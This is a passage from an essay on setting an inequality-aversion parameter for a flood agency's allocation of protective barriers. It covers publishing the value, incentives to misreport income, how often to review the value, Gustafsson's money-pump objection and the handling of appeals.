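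A disaster could make the usual value unsuitable even for ordinary incomes. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) studies rules whose inequality aversion changes with the general level of welfare. As conditions worsen, some rules become more utilitarian and others give more weight to the worst off. The second pattern fits education spending in past crises, when governments shifted money towards programmes for vulnerable students. The isoelastic function is scale invariant, so it cannot represent either pattern. The council should therefore decide in advance whether the system will keep running after a major flood.

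### Safeguards

Publishing the value lets people criticise it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives this as one purpose of the Model Spec, which the company pairs with a process for changing it. The flood agency would need to publish more than "η = 1.25", because few residents would understand that. It should also publish the income floor and some examples, such as that a pound for a household on £8,000 counts as much as £18 for one on £80,000. Publication gives applicants a reason to understate their incomes. At η = 2, reporting £7,000 instead of £8,000 raises a household's weight by 31 percent, so the agency would have to check incomes more carefully.

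Switching values, like those in the table of three households, show which decisions depend on the choice of η, but 10,000 applications would produce too many to read. A more useful summary would give the share of the budget that would go to different homes if η were 0.25 higher or lower. Officials could then review those homes individually. A small share would reassure the council about the choice of η, but not about the estimates of flood damage.

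A review date keeps an old value from staying in use only because no one reconsidered it, but frequent changes have a drawback. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that someone who always follows the moral theory they find most plausible can make a series of choices that is worse, by every theory they take seriously, than the opposite choices. He extends the objection to the Borda rule and variance voting.

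The agency could make the same mistake by changing η. Suppose η is 0.5 in the first year, and the agency saves the richest household £200 instead of saving the poorest £50. The next year it raises η to 2, and saves the poorest household £50 instead of saving the richest £4,000. The opposite choices would have saved the poorest household the same £50 and the richest £4,000 instead of £200. This is a reason to review η every few years rather than after every new survey.

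Appeals can correct a wrong income or add facts that the formula ignores, such as a disability that makes evacuation dangerous. An appeal against η itself is harder to justify because the budget is fixed, so a higher weight for one applicant takes a barrier from another who is not at the hearing. The agency should direct complaints about η to the council and report how many it receives. The agency could also reserve part of the budget for successful appeals, so that nobody loses a barrier already promised. Applicants with time and professional advice will appeal more often than others, so an independent reviewer should also check a random sample of refusals from households that did not appeal.
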